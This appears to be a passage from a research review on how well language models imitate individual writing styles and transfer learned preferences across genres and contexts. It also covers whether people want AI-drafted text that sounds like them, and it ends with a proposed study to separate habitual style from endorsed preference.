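Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested imitation within a genre on 400 real authors. They gave six language models five texts by an author and a summary of another text by the same person, which the models then had to write. Programs trained on human writing judged the results in two ways. Verification asked whether the imitation and the original shared an author. Attribution asked whether the real author was among the five likeliest candidates. The results for Gemini 2.0 Flash were typical:

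| Genre | Verification, no samples | Verification, five samples | Attribution, no samples | Attribution, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 93.9% | 97.4% | 87.7% | 92.2% |
| Email | 86.0% | 96.4% | 28.9% | 59.6% |
| Forums | 53.3% | 65.9% | 19.1% | 35.6% |
| Blogs | 10.4% | 21.3% | 19.6% | 44.3% |

With five samples, all six models passed verification about 95% to 97% of the time on news and email, but 50% to 66% on forums and 17% to 21% on blogs. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate people's styles in structured genres but struggle with informal writing.

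The high scores for news are weak evidence of imitation, however. Gemini scored 93.9% without seeing any of the journalist's writing, probably because news articles resemble one another and each journalist covers particular subjects. The gain from adding samples is a better measure of what the model learned about the author. In attribution, that gain was 31 percentage points for email and 25 for blogs, but under 5 for news.

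Variety in the samples seemed to help even within one genre. When the researchers chose five emails on the same topic as the target, average attribution fell from 69% to 36%. They suggest that the narrower selection showed fewer of the author's habits. Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference.

The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier. In *PERSONALBENCH*, Sawant (2026) found a similar gap for 50 bloggers, though with two fairly small open models. On a measure of authorial similarity, two sets of posts by the same blogger scored 0.756 on average, and sets by different bloggers scored 0.626. The main model's imitations scored only about 0.50 against their targets, so they were less like the target's posts than another blogger's posts typically were. The imitations varied with the target, but all still read like the model's own writing.

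A more recent system did better in conversation. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built it from ten years of one author's messages. Friends and colleagues then chatted with the author and the system at the same time, on topics such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper. They identified the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, which is not significantly better than guessing, though a real difference could easily go undetected in so few rounds. The system also drew on biographical facts and personality, so its success was not due to style alone.

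DITTO's user study also covered only one genre, since participants judged further emails for their own tasks. Wang and colleagues say they could not test imitation across genres because they lacked collections in which the same person writes in several.

### Recognising an author in a new genre

Research on identifying authors suggests that some of a person's style can survive a change of genre. Wang's survey describes a collection in which 21 students wrote on several topics in several genres. A program identified the writer 94% of the time when the topic was missing from its training data, and 82% of the time when the genre was missing. Guessing would have been right about 5% of the time, so a good deal of the students' style carried over. Other results in the survey are far worse. On a 2023 test that compared texts from different types of discourse, one system had an AUC of 0.53, where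 0.5 is guessing.

The training data explain part of the difference. In an experiment with fan fiction, a program learned to tell two authors apart when each wrote about a different fictional world. It was right 100% of the time, but only 44.6% of the time after the researchers swapped the worlds, because it had mostly learned to recognise the worlds. In *The Importance of Suppressing Domain Style in Authorship Analysis* (2020), programs instead trained on both authors writing about the same two worlds, so the world no longer indicated the author. Most of these programs were right about 92% of the time on a third world.

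*Separating Style from Substance* (Fincke and Boschee, 2024) describes training examples that cross genres as extremely scarce. Fincke and Boschee selected examples that discouraged their program from relying on topic. This produced a relative improvement of 62.7% in its performance across genres, and of 16.6% when they tested each genre separately.

All of this concerns recognizing a writer, which requires only a few traits to stay the same from one task to the next. An assistant writing a condolence letter for a user also has to know which of the user's traits should change.

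### Storing preferences by context

One response to register variation is to record where a model learned each preference. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) does this in PRELUDE, a framework for learning from the corrections people make to a model's drafts. Its method, CIPHER, uses a language model to describe a preference that would explain each correction, such as "bullet points, brief", and stores the description with a numerical summary of the document. For a new document, CIPHER finds up to five of the most similar earlier ones, merges the preferences stored with them and writes a draft based on the result.

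GPT-4 played the user, whose preferences depended on the source of the document. News stories had to be retold for young children, for example, and encyclopedia articles had to be in bullet points. Emails to friends had to be informal, and reports to superiors respectful. The assistant was not told the source. The researchers counted how many tokens (words or parts of words) the user inserted, deleted or replaced over 200 documents.

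| Method | Edits to summaries | Edits to emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One general preference from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, five similar documents | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The user's true preferences | 6,573 | 1,851 |

On summaries, learning a single general preference worked worse than learning nothing. Gao and colleagues suggest that the preference made the model write in one style, which needed heavy correction wherever it was wrong. An assistant that inferred from office email that a user is terse could make the same mistake when drafting a condolence letter.

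The simulated user's preferences were designed to conflict, so the result doesn't show how much real people's preferences vary. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found other faults in the benchmark. Near-synonyms such as "short", "brief" and "concise" appear in four of the five sets of preferences for summaries, and the assistant's draft influences what the user ends up with. They also argue that recognising the context is a separate problem from inferring the preference.

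PRELUDE doesn't test the assistant on new types of document, because every type recurs. CIPHER retrieves the most similar documents in its memory, even if they aren't very similar. If its memory held only office emails, it would apply the preferences it learned from them to a condolence letter.

### Which variation a learned reward needs

The fan-fiction programs improved when their training data separated author from subject. A reward function needs similar variation before anyone can trust it in a new situation. Suppose that a person's reward for a text depends on its warmth W and length L, each scored 1 or 0:

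r = aW + bL

At work, this person always chooses between a warm, long email and a cool, short one, and the short one has a reward higher by 2. If warmth adds a to the reward and length adds b, then a + b = −2. From this alone, the person may dislike warmth, length or both. On holiday, the choice is between a warm, short postcard and a cool, long letter, and the postcard's reward is higher by 4, so a − b = 4. Together, these equations give a = 1 and b = −3. The person likes warmth but dislikes length more, and chose cool emails at work only because the warm ones were long.

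The rule is the same with more features. Let d₁, …, dₙ be the differences in features between the options in the training choices, and let d* be the difference in a new choice. If the training choices reveal the reward gap for each of their own differences, they determine the gap for the new choice exactly when

d* = c₁d₁ + … + cₙdₙ

for some numbers c₁, …, cₙ. The new gap is then the same combination of the known gaps. Otherwise, some reward function fits all the training choices perfectly and still gives the wrong answer to the new one.

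If a new task involves a feature that never varied in the writing samples, such as the price of flowers, a model cannot learn from the samples how much weight the person gives it. To learn the weights of ten features separately, a model needs at least ten independent kinds of comparison.

The calculation also assumes that the weights stay the same from one situation to another. If the person wants warmth in postcards but not in work email, combining the two equations gives a false result. Samples from the old situation can't rule out such a difference, so a model needs some evidence from the new one. For the condolence letter, that evidence could be as little as the person's choice between two drafts.

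### From one kind of choice to another

Recent tests with purchase histories and other records of behaviour fit this account. *MemoryCD* (2026) keeps the task the same but changes the type of product. When GPT-5 had a user's history with electronics, its average error on home and kitchen products fell from 0.43 to 0.30, and Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 0.9 to 0.55. Users' history with books helped much less, and on many measures hardly at all. Brand, durability and function matter for both electronics and kitchen products, while taste in books has little bearing on either.

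*Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) presents a method that writes a summary of a user's preferences from their behaviour in one kind of task, such as recommendations, and uses it in another, such as conversation. The method worked substantially better than the alternatives in both directions. This shows that a written summary can be useful beyond the task it came from, but the comparison doesn't measure how much of what the user wanted was lost in the transfer.

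Some loss seems normal when learned preferences are applied to a new domain. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) calls reliable transfer between domains a central challenge. Its method reduced the usual drop in win rate by 47.9%, leaving slightly more than half of it.

### Predicting choices in a new area of life

A person's preferences in one area of life can help predict their preferences in another if both reflect the same personality trait. *PACIFIC* (2026) tested whether a model could answer questions about a user's preferences from five of that user's preferences on other subjects. The model was right 46.25% of the time when the five reflected a mixture of traits, and 82.5% of the time when they came from other areas of life but reflected the same trait as the question. For instance, a liking for detailed itineraries might help predict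 how someone wants to save money, if both come from conscientiousness.

The researchers had already labelled the preferences by trait, so the model didn't have to identify the relevant ones. Writing samples come without such labels. Adding unrelated preferences also lowered accuracy, so giving a model everything a person has written may make its predictions worse.

For *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 42 people instead kept daily logs of things like meals, work, exercise and shopping for four to six weeks. They also answered 100 multiple-choice questions, with four options each, about their preferences in eight areas of life. Of 54 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the best predicted 55.0% of these answers correctly from the logs. A description of the person and a deliberately vague summary of their survey answers raised the best score to 73.2%. Zhang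 and colleagues describe transfer from one area to another as "uneven and sometimes noisy". Even the 55% score may overstate how well models can infer preferences from daily logs, because about half of the logged events were artificial, and the researchers had written some of them to hint at the participants' preferences.

#### Digital twins

The largest test on tasks this different used digital twins, which are language models set up to answer as particular people would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new preregistered studies with both the people and their twins. The 164 outcomes included willingness to share a news article and attitudes to hiring by algorithm.

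| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale. Random answers scored 0.629, so a score of about 0.75 is less impressive than it looks. Twins given the 500 answers were not significantly more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts. The 500 answers did improve the correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers. But a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Other models and settings, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not raise the average correlation above 0.232.

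Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report much higher figures in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on subjects from their childhoods to their views on society. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 read each transcript and predicted the person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Its predictions were right 69.4% of the time.

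When the participants answered the same questions two weeks later, they gave the same answers 79.5% of the time. Dividing the model's accuracy by each person's own consistency gives about 88%. An earlier version of the study reported 85% on this relative measure, which is not comparable to Peng's 0.20. Giving everyone the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, or about 75% of the participants' consistency.

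The studies also calculate their main correlations differently, as Peng and colleagues point out. Theirs measure how well the twins rank people on each question, whereas Park's measure how well the model predicts which of a person's answers are high and which are low. A model can do well on Park's measure by predicting the typical answers for everyone. In five economic games, in which participants decided how much real money to share or risk, Park's interview-based simulations had a correlation of 0.48 within each person but only 0.11 across people.

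Park and colleagues also report the correlation across people for other outcomes, which allows a fairer comparison:

| What the model predicted from interviews | Correlation across people | The same people two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes, on questions with ordered answers | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Personality traits | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Choices in economic games | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The figures for attitudes are estimates of an underlying correlation and tend to be somewhat higher than ordinary correlations. But the model predicted attitudes and personality far better than Peng's twins predicted their outcomes, so the choice of statistic explains only part of the gap. Another part is probably how closely the interviews related to the task. They contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring about four in ten, even after the researchers had removed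 questions that overlapped with the interview. They offered much less information about how someone would divide money with a stranger. Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion would not be worth conducting if the task concerned exercise.

Neither study tried to learn about people from their writing style. Peng's twins used survey answers, and Park's simulations used people's spoken accounts of their lives, so a correlation of 0.20 is not an upper limit on what style could reveal. In one of Park's additional tests, a model reduced the interviews to bullet points, which kept the facts but removed the participants' wording. Accuracy on the attitude questions fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%, so the wording added very little beyond the content. The test can't show what the wording would have revealed by itself, because the model never received it without the content.

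## Whether people want text that sounds like them

An assistant that writes exactly like its user helps only if the user wants to keep writing that way. If much of writing is habit, people will probably sometimes reject their own style when they notice it or see an alternative. One participant in the study by Yun and colleagues, for example, resolved to drop his filler words. Several recent studies that let people edit, choose or reject text give some idea of how often people want to change their style.

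### Editing a draft into one's own style

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied writing in which people care about sounding like themselves. Each participant chose six of eight tasks, such as wedding vows, an apology or a condolence letter, and planned what to say, using invented details. They wrote two of the texts alone. For the other four, OpenAI's o4-mini turned their notes into a draft, which they edited for at least two minutes to reflect their personal style. The analysis covers 81 of the 100 participants. It excludes anyone who never edited a draft, some of whom may have been happy with the model's style.

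The researchers measured style with LUAR, a model that represents each text as a vector (a list of numbers) and has learned from Reddit posts to give texts by the same author similar vectors. The similarity of two texts with vectors u and v is

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Given one of a participant's unassisted texts, LUAR picked out the other from 81 candidates 45% of the time. Guessing would succeed about 1% of the time, so LUAR does detect something personal.

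Editing made the drafts more like the participant's own writing, by about half a standard deviation. The drafts moved more towards that person's style than towards other participants' styles, so people were not just making the text sound generally human. But the edited drafts were still much closer to the model's writing than to the participant's. *Beating the Style Detector* (Maier, Zaiss and Bayer, 2026) reanalysed the data and added imitations by two newer models, which were given one of the participant's unassisted texts and wrote from scratch.

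| Text | Average similarity to an unassisted text by the participant |
|---|---|
| o4-mini's draft | 0.498 |
| The draft after the participant's edits | 0.546 |
| Imitation by Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.643 |
| Imitation by GPT-5.5 | 0.649 |
| The participant's other unassisted text | 0.701 |

Participants' edits closed 24% of the gap (0.048 of 0.203), while the models' imitations closed 71% to 75%. Each model came closer than the participant's edit on more than three-quarters of the tasks. By this measure, the imitations were more like the participants' own writing than the participants' edits of someone else's draft were.

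On average, however, the participants rated their edited drafts as just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. Their ratings correlated with LUAR's measurements at only 0.24. For future writing where style matters, 58 said they would prefer to edit a draft, 20 to write alone and 3 to use the draft unedited.

Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have overlooked traces of the model's style, or LUAR may count features that people don't consider part of their style. The edits partly support the second explanation. Unusual edits, including apparent typos, brought drafts closer to the author's own writing, and few people want to keep their typos. Other edits looked more deliberate, such as changing "assistance" to "help", switching to British spelling, and adding religious language to eulogies and condolence letters. The religious language may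 reflect the writer's values, but the spelling probably doesn't.

The more participants thought a text sounded like them, the more willing they said they would be to use it, with a correlation of 0.77. Baumler and colleagues caution that saying one would use a text is different from using it. Nobody received these apologies, and someone who insists that an apology should sound like them might still send a generic one. The researchers had also told participants that a $3 bonus depended on keeping a consistent style, although everyone received the bonus. This may have made participants more attentive to their style than usual.

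### Suggestions fitted to a writer's voice

Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, asked 176 people to write an email without AI, then a proposal and a cover letter with AI suggestions, in varying order. The suggestions were at most a sentence long and appeared only on request. Half the participants first supplied a short writing sample. GPT-4o extracted five characteristics from it, such as tone and formality, to guide its suggestions.

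Participants rated how much each text felt like their own on a seven-point scale. This sense of ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the unassisted email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Fitting the suggestions to the writer's sample raised ownership by 0.43 points, even though it also raised the AI's share of the final text by about five percentage points. Effort and judged quality hardly changed.

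The drop in ownership may partly reflect the tasks, since people may feel less attached to a proposal than to an email. The effect of tailoring the suggestions to each writer is more reliable because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random. But only one group gave a writing sample, and knowing that the tool had read it could have made the suggestions feel more personal. The researchers could have ruled this out by collecting a sample from everyone and using only half of them.

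One participant's writing sample was a personal statement for graduate school. For the cover letter, the tool suggested "I thrive in dynamic environments where innovation meets impact". The sentence matches the sample's formal, aspirational tone, but many other applicants could have written it. A writer may accept such a sentence because it suits the occasion, whether or not it sounds like them.

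### Choosing a different style

People sometimes choose text that is less like their own. In the DITTO user study by Shaikh and colleagues, GPT-4's unpersonalised emails won 35 of 128 blind comparisons against emails that drew on the person's own demonstrations or instructions. Participants may have disliked the personal style, or GPT-4's emails may have been better written, since two of the competing methods used a much smaller model.

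In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026) had 20 employees of one organisation rank three unlabelled replies in each of ten workplace situations. One reply used a profile of the person's communication style, which a model had inferred from their meetings and chats. Another used their own answers to a questionnaire about communication style, and the third was generic. The replies based on the inferred profile did best overall, but some people preferred the generic ones, and in some situations participants on balance did too. Participants also rated how well each reply "aligned" with them, which combines how much it sounded like them with how much they liked it. Shang and colleagues distinguish the two, noting that a person who writes long, discursive emails may prefer concise ones from an AI.

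Blind choices are informative only if people can see the difference. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), annotators compared personalised and unpersonalised texts with a reference text and often judged both equally close, partly because the two had much the same content. A tie in a blind choice may therefore mean that people don't care about the style or that they can't see it.

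In the largest study of people choosing against their own writing, the writers knew which version was theirs. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on three political proposals each. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the person's rating of the proposal, notes or full paragraph, and the person could edit the result. Writers preferred the AI version in 63.0% of cases and their own in 15.7%. They had already written their own paragraphs, so they weren't choosing the AI version to save effort. In about half of the cases where they preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better.

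This is good evidence that many people will give up their own style for something clearer, at least when writing for a survey, but weaker evidence that they want everything that comes with the new style. Readers who didn't know which version was which rated the writers as more confident, by 7.8 points out of 100, and more extreme, by 4.5, when they read the AI versions. Most writers said they would not want to seem more extreme. Yet warning a new group about such effects did not reliably change how often people edited the AI version or preferred it.

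A choice between two whole paragraphs can't show which of their features a person wants. Someone may accept a more extreme tone to get clearer writing, or may not believe that a general warning applies to their own paragraph. Röttger and colleagues also trained models to score how far a draft distorted the writer's views, and used the scores to select drafts. This reduced the unwanted effects but made writers less likely to accept the selected drafts, so the qualities people liked and disliked may be hard to separate.

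People may also choose another style because of how others would judge their own. *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025) draws on interviews with Black users of AI writing tools. Some participants used the tools to make their sentences more "professional", while others felt that the output didn't reflect their voice. One told the tool whether the recipient was a friend or a professional contact and asked for language to suit. A writer who expects colleagues to look down on their dialect may choose standard English at work without thinking it is better than their dialect.

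### What an edit shows

In the DITTO study, people changed nearly half of the text in GPT-4's default drafts, on average, when they made their demonstrations. The mean edit distance, normalised for length, was 0.43 on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete rewrite). By contrast, the writers in the political study edited only 23% of their AI paragraphs, usually very lightly. Models had improved in the meantime, but the DITTO participants also had a reason to be thorough, because they knew that a model would learn from their edits.

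An edit is better evidence of a want than an old email because it involves a comparison. Suppose r(d) is how much the person likes a draft d, r(e) is how much they like the edited version e, and c is the effort of making the change. If they make it deliberately, then presumably

r(e) − r(d) > c

An old email doesn't show that its writer wants new text to sound like it, and leaving a draft unedited shows only that the person noticed nothing they thought worth fixing.

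This makes unedited text hard to interpret. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) analysed how 30 people revised AI summaries for children or busy managers. Participants commonly cut passages without rephrasing anything. The researchers point out that a participant might have left a summary unchanged because it was good or because they made little effort. The model that learned from the edits wrote that one user had "shortened the summary significantly", but not why, and its later summaries got no shorter. The study used GPT-4o. A current model would surely follow the instruction better, but it would still have to guess whether the user had cut a sentence because it was dull, too difficult or easy to remove.

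People's edits also depend on the draft they are given. Suppose an assistant writes "Dear Tom, I hope you are well" and the person who wrote the four office emails changes it to "Hi Tom". This shows that they prefer a short greeting to a long one. It doesn't show that they want a greeting, because they might also have accepted a draft that had none. An assistant could learn more by varying its drafts. If the person adds "Hi Tom" when there is no greeting and also shortens a long one to "Hi Tom", the draft can't explain the result. If they keep whatever greeting they are given, they either don't care about it or don't notice it.

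Edits also depend on what people expect of the tool. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, one user of a research assistant avoided its more complex options until feeling that it "understood the basics". A system that learned from those early choices could have inferred that the user liked simple reports.

### Reasons, ratings and questions

When asked for their reasons, people can give wrong answers. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of situations and asked them to choose the one in which they would rather have AI draft an email. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but their 750 choices were related to the effort of writing the email and not to urgency. A rule based on their stated priorities predicted 57.7% of the choices, compared with 58.9% for a rule that weighted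 every factor equally and 61.3% for one with weights based on behaviour.

These differences are small, the situations were hypothetical, and the study concerned when people want help rather than how they want to sound. Still, the results are a reason to test what people say about themselves. If the person who wrote the four emails says the emails are short because colleagues are busy, an assistant could offer a longer draft for a colleague who has asked for detail. If the person still cuts it to three lines, consideration for busy readers is probably not the whole explanation.

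Ratings are another source of evidence, and they can cover texts the person would never have written. A model can summarise someone's ratings as a short description of the values that seem to lie behind them. The description can keep most of the information that helps predict the person's further ratings, and the person can read and correct it. As with an inferred reward function, though, good predictions don't prove the description gives the person's real reasons.

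Showing people what a model has inferred about them can reveal errors that no comparison with their texts would catch. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* describes a research assistant that did well when evaluated with simulated users and language models as judges. Interviews with 21 real users then uncovered nine common kinds of error that this evaluation had missed. Some profiles attributed a trait found in a few of a person's papers to all of their work. Others mistook a convention of the field, such as listing a paper's contributions, for a personal characteristic.

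Users also rejected some statements that were accurate but unimportant to them. A judge that only checks statements against the person's papers would approve these statements, because the papers support them. The researchers gave four language models examples of the kinds of output users had liked and disliked, but the models predicted users' satisfaction no better than always giving the most common answer. Newer models may do better, but the users' judgements contained information that was not in their papers.

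People's answers can change during such a review. After seeing the evidence behind their profiles, participants in the study by Shang and colleagues revised some of their self-ratings and considered which version of themselves they wanted an agent to present. A single answer is therefore a less reliable record of what they wanted beforehand, but an endorsed preference requires this kind of reflection.

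### A study to separate habit from endorsed preference

None of these studies took a feature of someone's old messages and tested both whether the person chose it in a blind comparison and whether they wanted it after thinking it over. A study that did so could begin by collecting about 50 messages that each participant had already sent to colleagues, friends and family. A model would identify recurring features, such as missing greetings, and the researchers would check that each was common in that person's writing.

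Participants would then choose between pairs of drafts for real messages they were about to send. The drafts in each pair would be unlabelled and have the same content, but differ in one feature. Either would take one click to send, so participants would have no reason to pick the familiar version to save effort. Half the choices would have a short time limit, to bring out habits.

A week later, the researchers would show participants each feature with examples from their own messages and ask whether an assistant should keep it. They would phrase the question as "keep" for half the participants and "change" for the other half, in case the wording affected the answer. They would repeat the question after a month, and ask about each register separately. For a person who usually leaves out greetings, the results might look like this:

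| Unhurried blind choice | Decision after reflection | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No greeting | Leave it out, both times | Endorsed preference |
| Greeting | Add one, both times | Unwanted habit |
| Either, about equally | No firm view | Habit without a preference |
| No greeting | Add one, both times | A taste that conflicts with a considered aim |

To check that the answers were more than flattering self-descriptions, the researchers would have participants set their assistant's default for the following month and count how often they reversed it. If someone asked for greetings and then deleted most of them, the researchers would ask further questions before counting that person as endorsing greetings. With 200 participants, the researchers could estimate the share of people who endorse their own usual style on a given feature to within about seven percentage points.

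They would also give a model only the old messages and ask it to predict which features each person would keep. The baseline would be predictions based on how often people in general keep each feature. A model that imitated everyone perfectly but did no better than this baseline would have learned people's habits without learning which habits each person endorses.
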